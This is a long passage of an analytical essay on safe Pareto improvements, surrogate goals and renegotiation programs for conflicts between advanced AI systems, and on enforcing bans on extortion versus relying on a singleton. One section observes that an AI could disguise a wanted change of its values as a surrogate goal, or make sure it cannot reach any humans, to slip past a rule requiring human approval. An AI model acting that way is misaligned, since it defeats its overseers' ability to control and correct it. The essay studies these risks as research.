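Alice could submit a stubborn program that always picks slot 1. If Bob's program picks slot 2 by default but switches to slot 1 against a program like hers, she gets 3, but if his program is stubborn too, she gets nothing. Always picking slot 2 would get her 1 in either case, so she should be stubborn if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that his program will switch. If Bob reasons the same way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens.

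A renegotiation program gives them another chance. Alice keeps her stubborn program as a default and adds some instructions around it.

1. Check whether Bob's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, do what the default would do.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do when they met.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

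Both programs could name slot 3 as the replacement for a missed meeting, and each player would then get 1 instead of 0. In the territorial dispute, the two sides could simulate the war and honour the result. This would save each of them 50 while giving the stronger side the better chance of winning the territory, though they would have to agree on the simulator.

A safe Pareto improvement can still involve conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two parties are negotiating over the values of a powerful successor AI. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both can keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to seize control without using any doomsday device. One side may lose everything in the struggle, but both prefer that to the device being set off.

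Renegotiating looks like a safe choice for each player. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, or names a different improvement, Alice's program does what it would have done anyway. If both programs name the same improvement, she gains. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that Alice does at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one, assuming Bob's program won't treat hers worse for renegotiating.

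### A floor under the losses

Two players who name different improvements still end up in conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program contain a set of improvements that its owner would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players don't have to bargain over this rule, because a player who prefers another rule can get that rule's result by changing her set. They only have to choose the same rule, much as they have to choose the same programming language.

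Suppose each side has an even chance of winning the territory, but a war would now cost each of them 200. Fighting is then worth −150 to each. If they settled efficiently, the worst outcome for Alice would be that Bob takes everything and she gets 0. She can safely add to her set every outcome in which Bob gets 0 and she gets anything from 0 to 100. Bob can add every outcome in which she gets 0 and he gets anything from 0 to 100. These additions overlap only where both get 0, perhaps because they leave the territory empty. That wastes a territory worth 100, but each of them is 150 better off than after a war.

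The outcomes Alice adds are meant to give Bob no reason to be stubborn, because they leave him no better off than the 0 he could have had by letting her take everything. If she also accepted outcomes in which he got 20, he might refuse her favourite outcomes to get one of those. The outcomes she accepts also have to depend on his program, because one that spares her a war with one version of it might replace a better deal she could have had with another.

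DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to lose by adding these outcomes. If everyone adds them, each player gets at least as much as she would in the efficient outcome that is worst for her. In a simple dispute over how to divide something, each player therefore does at least as well as if she had fully conceded to the other's demand.

The guarantee therefore removes only conflicts worse than surrender. If the war had done 50 in harm to each side instead of 200, it would have been worth 0 to each, the same as giving up the territory. The guarantee would then add nothing, although tossing a coin for the territory would have given each side 50 on average. But threats of enormous harm motivate much of the case for a single controller, and for those threats the guarantee could prevent nearly all of the loss.

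Repeated renegotiation won't reliably do better either, even if each round has to leave both players better off than the last. If Alice expects Bob to accept something close to her favourite outcome by the final round, she will offer him only tiny improvements while she waits. If Bob expects the same of her, they may finish barely above the guaranteed minimum.

The proof also shows only that Alice doesn't lose by adding the fallback. To conclude that she will add it, we must also assume that players do so whenever it doesn't hurt them. That assumption seems reasonable when war is terrible. If Bob's program contains a matching fallback, and there is a 5% chance of a war that would leave her 150 worse off than the fallback would, adding hers gains her 7.5 on average. She would still come out ahead if he responded by taking an extra 5 from her. If war were only slightly worse than surrender,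 a small suspicion about his response could deter her.

### What the guarantee depends on

It is somewhat reasonable to assume that nobody punishes renegotiation. When Alice's program fails to agree on an improvement with Bob's, it behaves exactly like her default, so he has no new reason to respond to it differently. But this assumes that he bases his demands on a detailed reading of her program. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that he may prefer to consider only crude facts, such as whether she uses SPIs at all, because an agent that adapts to every detail of the other side's commitments is easier to exploit. The Bob who demanded 60 because he thought SPI users were soft did this. He can be right about SPI users in general even if Alice's own program is no softer than before.

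A more specific problem is that the 2025 paper's version of the program offers the fallback to anyone whose program renegotiates in the required form, however harshly. Suppose Alice's and Bob's defaults would lead to the war, worth −150 to each. Bob can accept an equal split, which gives him 50, or refuse anything below 90. He thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice's program would accept 90 for him and 10 for her.

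| What Bob will accept | His average payoff without the fallback | His average payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| An equal split | 50 | 50 |
| Nothing below 90 | −6 | 54 |

Refusing the equal split would be foolish without the fallback, but the fallback leaves Bob with little to lose, so he refuses, and Alice gets 6 on average instead of 50. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but Bob seems unlikely to meet them when he faces this program. The Center accepts that the program needs repair. Alice could make the fallback conditional on Bob not bargaining harder because of it, so that he would forfeit it by making his harsher demand. The Center thinks this repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

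DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players submit their programs independently, so neither can influence the other's choice by going first. But Alice might announce her program early, hoping Bob will adapt to it. If she has private information, Bob might also infer from her willingness to renegotiate that she fears a war. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument survives when players don't commit simultaneously, but it wants to check this more precisely. It also raises the possibility that advanced AIs could respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, as well as to the commitment itself.

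The model also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect they could construct SPIs for players with private information, but leave this for later work.

Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that Alice's program can verify what Bob's program would have done in situations that never arise. Otherwise Bob could list an outrageous demand as his "default", knowing that the SPI will protect him from the consequences. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider checks after the event, such as those a court could make, close to necessary for any outside enforcement. But even if a court can check whether Bob honoured the result of a token game, it can't observe what he would have demanded without one.

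Surrogate goals might need less verification. If Bob gives his AI a surrogate goal and hands over all the relevant decisions to it, Alice may only have to check that he has done both. The AI will then have a reason to avoid reckless demands, because it cares about the surrogate goal. The Center lists this as a question to investigate.

### Demands made in expectation of protection

An SPI can lose its benefit if it encourages higher demands, so a cautious counterpart will want some assurance that it won't encourage them. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two forms this assurance could take.

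- **Participation independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence when it has to set its demands before it knows who will take part. In the earlier division of 100, Alice prefers to demand 60 if the SPI will protect her and 50 if it won't. Suppose she must choose one demand now and thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will take part. Demanding 60 is worth 51.75 to her on average, so she commits to 60 whatever he does. She satisfies participation independence because Bob's decision doesn't change her demand. But she would have demanded only 50 if she had known that he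 wouldn't take part, so she violates foreknowledge independence.

| Alice's policy | Demand if Bob takes part | Demand if he declines | Demand had she known he would decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies neither condition | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Satisfies participation independence only | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Satisfies both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Once Alice has committed to 60, Bob might as well take part in the SPI. If his agent holds out for half, he gets 30 with the SPI and nothing without it. The SPI is therefore still good for him given Alice's demand, and the argument for participation independence is that it ensures this. But he would have had 50 if nobody had expected SPIs to be available. An agent that never uses SPIs does worst, because it faces Alice's higher demand without the SPI's protection.

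Foreknowledge independence would prevent this. If an AI's developers added an SPI and kept its demands at the level they would have chosen without one, they could be sure they hadn't made conflict more likely with AIs that don't use SPIs. The Center finds the exact argument for requiring this condition less clear, although some SPI researchers consider it important. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently. But Alice can still demand 60 because she expects Bob to renegotiate.

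Extortion shows how much this could matter. In the running example, Alice demands 10, and if she carries out her threat, she loses 1 and Bob loses 50. Assuming that 10 is the most she can demand, the lowest efficient payoffs are 0 for her and −10 for him. They could replace an executed threat with an outcome that has those payoffs, for instance by having Bob destroy 10 of his own resources. He would then lose 10 instead of 50, but Alice would lose nothing when he refused, instead of 1. Without the replacement, Bob could deter her by refusing more than 91% of the time. With it, even refusing 99% of the time wouldn't deter her, because she would gain 0.1 on average from each threat and never risk a loss. Bob might face so many more threats that he ends up worse off than without the replacement. Foreknowledge independence would require Alice to make only the threats that she would have made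 without the replacement.

This condition may be hard to meet over a long period, because a company may gradually shift to tougher negotiators years before it installs a surrogate goal. The Center wants to find out which bargaining decisions a developer would have to leave to a later AI that already has the surrogate goal.

The case for using an SPI at all also has a gap. The Center relates that Oesterheld has asked why an agent should compare the SPI only with its default strategy, when a surrogate goal plus a policy of refusing everything might look better. One possible answer is that Bob's AI adopts the surrogate goal first and chooses its bargaining policy afterwards, when it already cares about threats to the surrogate. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead try to close the gap by constructing an improvement that works for whatever strategy the agents would otherwise have chosen.

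### How early decisions could rule SPIs out

Agents could lose the chance to use an SPI by making these choices in the wrong order. An AI that fixes its demands first, knowing that it will adopt a surrogate goal later, has no stake in the threats those demands will provoke. Others may then refuse to threaten the surrogate goal because they suspect that the AI has inflated its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this incentive lock-out, because everyone can still carry out the SPI but no longer wants to. Waiting could have the same effect if counterparts who have already committed are harder to persuade.

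The Center uses the term "implementation lock-out" for cases where an agent can no longer carry out the SPI even if it wants to. For example, an AI in a commitment race might irrevocably commit to setting off a doomsday device if anyone refuses its demand. It may later see that both sides would prefer a conflict without the device, but its earlier commitment would prevent it from agreeing to one.

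Sensible safety rules could cause the same problem. Suppose developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to stop it from drifting away from human goals. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the surviving AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal for later conflicts because nobody would be left to approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be optimistic, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would have an incentive to describe the change as a surrogate goal, or to make sure it couldn't reach anyone. The developers would need a way to tell genuine surrogate goals from false ones when no human is there to judge.

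A ban on changing values doesn't rule out every SPI. An AI can respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones without caring about the surrogate in any other setting, and a renegotiation program changes only what the AI does after a clash. Developers who want to keep such a ban could still allow these narrower arrangements, as long as the AI's other instructions don't forbid such commitments.

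The Center hopes to compile a checklist of early decisions that developers and AIs should avoid. It concedes that a checklist may not help much if the main danger comes from commitment races in general, or if AIs would avoid most of the mistakes once they knew about SPIs. Telling AIs to keep their options open could also go wrong if they then delayed commitments that would have made SPIs possible.

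### Whether AI systems would adopt SPIs unprompted

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AIs will probably use SPIs by default, since an AI advanced enough to start a catastrophic conflict might be expected to work out how to make it less harmful. But the Center doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Earlier AIs or the people directing them may already have ruled out SPIs. AIs may improve in other abilities without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways to bargain. Even if nobody has ruled SPIs out, a conflict may break out before anyone has put one in place.

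The Center mentions two precedents for replacing war with something less destructive. One is single combat, in which two champions fight on behalf of their armies. The other is counting coup, a practice among Plains peoples of North America in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. Both suggest that rivals don't need a formal theory to find less harmful substitutes for killing each other. But an army whose champion had lost could still decide to fight, whereas an SPI between AIs would rest on commitments that neither side could easily break.

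Evidence about current AI models is thin. The Center says that, in its own experience, they are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. This is an anecdotal judgement and not the result of a systematic test. The Center plans to test whether models

- recommend commitments that would rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for such a commitment
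- fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help
- misunderstand what an SPI is, or reject one because they have misjudged the other side's incentives
- express too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute
- make a high-stakes commitment without looking into SPIs, despite having the time and the tools to do so.

The planned research begins with conversations and moves on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It is expected to find clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it is uncertain how much the results will reveal about future systems.

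The closest published experiments, by Oesterheld and colleagues, tested whether a model could carry out a surrogate-goal policy that the researchers had chosen for it. The researchers split the task into simpler steps, partly because they suspected that language models didn't understand surrogate goals well. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it, and so gave in to pointless threats until the prompt was clarified. In a real negotiation, a threatener might exploit such a misunderstanding by finding a pointless threat that works and costs her less than burning money. Because the models never had to decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, the experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI would agree to an SPI when it suspects that the other side will respond by demanding more.

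## What losses remain, and whether preventing them needs a central authority

Even if most agents adopt surrogate goals or SPIs, some executed threats will still do real harm. The earlier formula for the value of the future can show how much this matters, with t as the share of all resources spent on executed threats and k as the weight of bads relative to goods. Suppose that a fraction d of the spending on executed threats now falls on harmless targets, as when Alice burns her own money. The future is then worth

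V = 1 − t − k(1 − d)t

The full t remains because burned money does no good either. If executed threats use 1% of resources, the values are as follows.

| Share of threat spending that falls on harmless targets, d | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.49 | −4.01 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They suggest that partial protection is worth a lot when k is 100, but that someone who puts k at 1,000 needs nearly complete protection.

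The table assumes that protection doesn't change the number of executed threats. If people make more threats because they expect less harm from them, some of the gain disappears. With k at 100, all of it disappears once executed threats become twice as common if d is 50%, or about nine times as common if d is 90%.

Also, d measures resources, not the number of threats. If 90 out of 100 executed threats hit a surrogate but the other ten each use ten times as many resources, d is only 47%. This could happen if the surrogate limits the size of a threat, as a single platinum sphere would, and Alice has to go back to threatening Bob himself to make a bigger one. Private information also lowers d, because Bob can't be sure which target Alice can attack with fewer resources.

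### What extortionists keep

The formula leaves out what targets lose by giving in. An SPI can't prevent this loss, because it has to leave every party at least as well off as it would be without the SPI, including an extortionist who would have succeeded. The limit that DiGiovanni and colleagues put on each side's losses doesn't help either, because if Alice can demand everything Bob owns, the limit still allows Bob to lose everything.

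Suppose that extortionists end up with a share e of all resources and spend it on things that are worthless on the view in question. The value of the future falls to

V = 1 − e − t − k(1 − d)t

With e at 40%, t at 1%, k at 100 and d at 99%, this is 0.58. Once surrogates work well, transfers could therefore cause far greater losses than executed threats. But those losses can't exceed the good the resources would have done, whereas executed threats can make the future worse than nothing. So someone with a high k should be willing to lose a lot to extortionists to avoid real harm, unless the extortionists would use what they gain to do harm.

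Refusal has the opposite strengths. It prevents transfers when it deters Alice, but leaves Bob exposed when it doesn't.

### Combining refusal with a surrogate goal

Suppose 100 people might threaten Bob, each demanding 10 and able to inflict a loss of 50. Ninety of them make a threat only if they expect to profit, and the other ten threaten him whatever his policy. All of them carry out their threats if he refuses. If Bob has a surrogate goal, 90% of the threats carried out are against it.

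| Bob's policy | Threats | Lost to payments | Lost to real harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse half the time, no surrogate | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Refuse half the time, with a surrogate | 100 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Always refuse, no surrogate | 10 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Always refuse, with a surrogate | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The combination does best by a wide margin, but the last row is based on the assumption that the ten stubborn threateners are as willing as anyone to attack the surrogate. They may be less willing, because people who ignore Bob's refusal policy may ignore his surrogate too. If all ten ignore it, he loses 500, the same as without a surrogate.

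A threatener who has only misjudged how often Bob refuses may still notice the surrogate and prefer it. One who committed to hurting Bob before he adopted the surrogate can't switch to it. If she is punishing Bob to frighten other people, she might be content to burn her money if they have the same surrogate, since this shows she will do what their agents fear. Otherwise, she has more reason to hurt Bob himself.

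A threatener who knows about the surrogate still needs a reason to target it. Bob can give Alice one without making threats profitable if his agent refuses threats against him more often than threats against the surrogate, and keeps both refusal rates above the 91% that deters her. Suppose the agent refuses 99% of threats against Bob and 92% of threats against the surrogate. Alice then loses 0.89 on average from threatening Bob and 0.12 from threatening the surrogate, so she does best to make no threat, but if she makes one, she should target the surrogate. She would still prefer the surrogate if attacking it cost her 80% more than attacking Bob. If attacking the surrogate cost her half as much as attacking Bob, threatening it would become profitable, so Bob still needs a rough idea of her costs.

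The agent must actually give in to the threat in the other 8% of cases. If Alice suspected that the agent would refuse every threat against the surrogate, she would expect to lose 1 by threatening the surrogate and 0.89 by threatening Bob, so she would go back to threatening Bob.

Unlike a surrogate goal alone, the combined policy makes Alice worse off by taking away what she would have gained. It is therefore not an SPI, and she may try to punish Bob for adopting it. Baumann advises installing the surrogate before adopting tougher policies, to make such punishment harmless. But some arrangements, such as a token game, need Alice's agreement, and Bob can't expect it if she knows that he will use them alongside a policy designed to leave her with nothing.

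### Harm without a threat

Some agents might want to cause harm for its own sake. Burning money wouldn't replace the harm for these agents, because they aren't using it to get something else. Paying them to stop would reward anyone who acquired or faked the same desire.

Such agents could matter a great deal even if they were rare. If k is 100 and they spend 0.1% of all resources on harm that they want, the value of the future falls by about 0.1. Executed threats that take up 1% of resources lower it by only 0.02 if 99% of them fall on harmless targets. So as surrogates work better, harm that nobody threatened makes up a larger share of the remaining loss.

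Wars can also start without a threat. SPIs can prevent some of them, for instance by replacing a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. But an aggressor who relies on surprise may not want to propose a lottery, because the proposal would warn the other side. Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and Alice would win 90% of the time if she attacked without warning but only 60% of the time if Bob were prepared. A surprise attack is worth 80 to her. If she proposes a lottery, Bob can prepare for war and then offer her only a 60% chance, which is worth 60. So she attacks, even though both of them would have preferred a lottery with a 90% chance for her to the surprise attack.

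The definition of an SPI also covers only the parties to the dispute. If Alice and Bob settle it by dividing a third party's land, both may gain while the third party loses the land. Bystanders benefit when two powers replace a war with a lottery, but only as a side effect of the powers protecting themselves.

Beings who can't bargain are in the weakest position. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many groups have won better treatment through protest, strikes and persuasion. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though it might still be bad. Such beings can be mistreated without anyone making a threat, so preventing extortion might not improve their treatment.

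Animals and digital minds do better if someone with resources cares about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority could pay for better treatment, provided it was cheap. But if Bob is known to pay for this, Alice can start mistreating animals or digital minds so that he will pay her to stop. A surrogate goal would help here. If Bob's agent cares as much about Alice burning money as about her mistreating animals, she can threaten to burn money instead, which makes the animals safer even though nobody bargains on their behalf. A surrogate goal would not help animals that Alice mistreats because the mistreatment itself is profitable.

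### Whether everyone has to take part

A surrogate goal mainly protects the agent that adopts it, so each agent has its own reason to adopt one. It also doesn't push threateners toward other targets, since threatening Bob remains as profitable as before. If 95% of possible targets adopt surrogates, and each surrogate draws 95% of the threats against its owner, d is about 90%. With t at 1% and k at 100, the future is worth about 0.89 even if no one forces the remaining 5% to adopt one. With k at 1,000, it is worth only about 0.01, and the case for enforcement is much stronger.

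SPIs that depend on a joint agreement need something to hold the two parties to it, but those parties can use an SPI even if nobody else does.

One person's response to threats also affects others. If Bob becomes known for refusing, Alice may threaten Carol instead. If Alice can't tell Bob and Carol apart, she has more reason to threaten both when either one gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they contribute, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. It predicts that the agents most vulnerable to extortion will contribute the most. Most agents should still favour such measures as long as they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them, but an agent that becomes confident it will only make threats no longer has this reason to favour them.

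That suggests agreeing on a ban early, before anyone knows who will be strong enough to extort whom. But an agent that later finds itself strong will want to leave the agreement, so something has to stop it.

### Drawing a legal line

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent threats that destroy value while also being stable and acceptable to everyone, so they think extortion could be a problem even in a future where powerful agents live under a common law. They point out that existing laws cover many threats. Threatening to commit a crime is often itself a crime, the law of duress protects people who enter a contract unwillingly or without a reasonable alternative, and blackmail laws typically deal with threats to harm the victim. Yet these laws still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests to them that it may be very hard to define objectively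 which threats to prohibit.

For example, suppose it is legal to keep hens in crowded cages, and Alice says she will open such a farm unless Bob pays her. She isn't threatening to commit a crime or to touch Bob or his property. He has a reasonable alternative, in the legal sense, because he can refuse and carry on with his life. But if he cares enough about hens, her threat may work as well as a threat against him would.

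The gaps in existing law are only weak evidence that nobody could close them. Few people today make threats of this kind, so legislators have had little reason to deal with them. Courts also struggle to establish what someone would have done if she had no hope of influencing the victim, and this may be easier with an AI whose goals others can inspect. But a ban based on motives would give threateners a reason to change their motives. Alice could make herself really want to run the farm, then truthfully tell Bob that she will open it unless he compensates her for giving it up. To stop her, the law would also have to ban acquiring goals in order to gain leverage.

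A different kind of law would ban the harm itself, whatever the motive. A ban on crowded cages would stop Alice from opening her farm, whether as a threat, for profit or out of cruelty, so it would also protect animals that nobody bargains for. But passing such a law requires people to agree on what counts as harm. If Bob is the only person who minds a certain kind of sculpture, nobody else will vote to ban it, and Alice can go on threatening to make one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that general disapproval of extortion can protect rare values like Bob's, whereas only people who share a value will disapprove of the particular harm to it.

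Laws against particular harms can also be oppressive. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things that it cares little about but that a minority values highly. They give MDMA and psychedelics as possible examples. The more kinds of harm a global law covers, the more its makers have to decide what everyone may value. A law against threats avoids most of these decisions, but it would not prevent cruelty or neglect.

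### Whether an enforced ban is already a singleton

Suppose the independent powers agree to ban threats. If they can enforce the ban against anyone, an advocate of a single controller can reply that they have created one. Bostrom's definition of such a controller is broad enough to include a machine that only enforces a few background conditions, and even some self-enforcing moral codes. If the powers can't enforce the ban against the strongest of them, that power can still extort the rest. So the ban seems either to require a single controller or to fail against the power it most needs to restrain.

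The objection is partly right. But Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton only if it is "sufficiently prescriptive" to make world society act together towards a goal. A rule that only forbids threats doesn't give anyone a goal. Its followers could use their galaxies for different purposes or leave them unused. A singleton in his sense also controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory, which a ban on threats could leave to the independent powers.

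This reply works less well for a single machine that enforces the ban by itself. If it can defeat any threatener, it can probably also impose taxes or a religion, and everyone else depends on its choosing not to. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or keep expanding its powers, but he accepts that some would. A narrow rule offers little protection if the enforcer can change it. The main objection to a single controller was that nobody could correct it if its values were bad, and this applies equally to a powerful machine that currently enforces only one rule.

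A ban needn't concentrate power in this way. If enforcing it takes many powers acting together, they can use their combined strength for other purposes only when enough of them agree, so a single power whose values change for the worse can't redirect the whole arrangement. One might still call this a singleton under a broad enough definition, but that would concede little, because the case for one controller was meant to support giving a single agent control, not just having a rule that everyone obeys.

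A body with less power than a world controller might be enough to prevent some threats. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two parties negotiate by submitting programs to a central server. Such a server could reject any program that threatens harm, without controlling anyone's territory. But this would stop only agents that can't commit themselves without the server. An agent that can bind itself by rewriting its own goals could make its threat outside the server.

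Setting up a central enforcer could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force would be costly and risky when its opponents have significant power. If some powers refused to join, the founders would have to leave them outside the ban, buy their agreement or threaten them.

### Enforcement by many independent powers

The alternative is for the powers to enforce the ban on each other. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets could form coalitions to punish threateners, or pledge to support each other if anyone threatens them. It also considers counterthreats by a single target. In its main example, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and demands $1,000 for not doing so. Now suppose Bob is certain to retaliate if she does, by spending $1,000 to destroy $2,000 of her money. In effect, carrying out her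 threat now costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. By the rule for how often Bob must refuse, he can deter her by refusing more than 29% of the time, instead of 67%. (This assumes that he can still find $1,000 after losing his $10,000.)

A coalition can reduce how often the target of a threat has to refuse. In the running example, Bob on his own has to refuse more than 91% of the time. If ten other powers each promise to impose a loss of 2 on the threatener for carrying out the threat, and all of them keep their promise, he has to refuse only 32% of the time. If only five keep it, he has to refuse 48% of the time. So a coalition can be useful even if it is unreliable and has far less power than a singleton.

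Each member would rather let the others punish Alice, since whoever punishes her gives something up and all the members share the benefits. If the members can read each other's commitments, each could promise to punish her only if enough others have made the same promise, so nobody would have to act alone. But they would still have to agree on whether Alice had made a threat or just driven a hard bargain, and her allies could dispute that she had made a threat.

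These promises are themselves threats, since the coalition wouldn't otherwise punish Alice and does so because punishment hurts her. So a ban that independent powers enforce would still use some threats to prevent others.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats such punishment as retaliation, a response to someone else's harmful act, and suggests that people accept retaliation because it makes most of them better off. By that standard, even a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency can be legitimate, although it technically extorts help from someone who cares only about himself. Unlike extortion, which is a serious danger to innocent agents, a ban on threats is no danger to an agent that never threatens anyone.

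A weakness of this standard is that an arrangement can benefit most people and still be cruel to a few. A coalition might decide that some minority's way of life threatens everyone else, and use its promises of mutual support to suppress that minority. Others may also find it hard to tell whether a power is collecting weapons to punish threateners or to make threats itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns of this ambiguity, and also that being willing to use counterthreats can escalate a conflict.

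Enforcers might also profit from their position. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2023), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a dominant country that can coordinate threats across many separate economic relationships. It can use these threats to enforce agreements with foreign governments and firms, but also to demand higher prices, tariffs and political concessions from them. The more effective a coalition's punishments are, the more its leading member could gain by using them for extortion. Sharing the leadership would reduce this danger but make the coalition slower to act.

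It isn't obvious that a leader is necessary. *Contra Schelling*, an article on coercive strategy between states, argues that Schelling's assumptions about how a hegemon coerces others were already doubtful during the Cold War and fit even less well in a world of many connected, autonomous powers. But this doesn't show that a coalition would coerce others any better.

The damage from enforcement depends on what the coalition threatens. It could threaten to stop trading with an extortionist or to confiscate some of her property, instead of attacking what she values most. These punishments waste resources but don't produce the suffering that makes k so large. Suppose they use up 1% of all resources and reduce the share spent on executed threats from 1% to 0.2%. With k at 100 and no surrogates, the future is worth about 0.79, compared with −0.01 without enforcement. If would-be extortionists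 had surrogate goals of their own, the coalition could threaten those goals when milder punishments weren't enough.

Refusing to trade won't work against a power that already produces everything it needs, as an advanced AI with its own factories and energy may do. Confiscation works only if the coalition is strong enough to take the power's property. A self-sufficient power that was stronger than all its potential opponents combined could therefore ignore the ban, and it might have become that strong by extorting enough from them beforehand.

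Mutual enforcement also won't necessarily lead to a ban on threats. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point to the folk theorems, which show that when players can make suitable commitments, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself alone. The possible equilibria might include a world in which everyone punishes extortionists and a world in which everyone punishes targets who refuse to pay. Which one the powers reach could depend on the commitments they make first, so a coalition against threats has the best chance if it forms before any member is strong enough to prefer the second.
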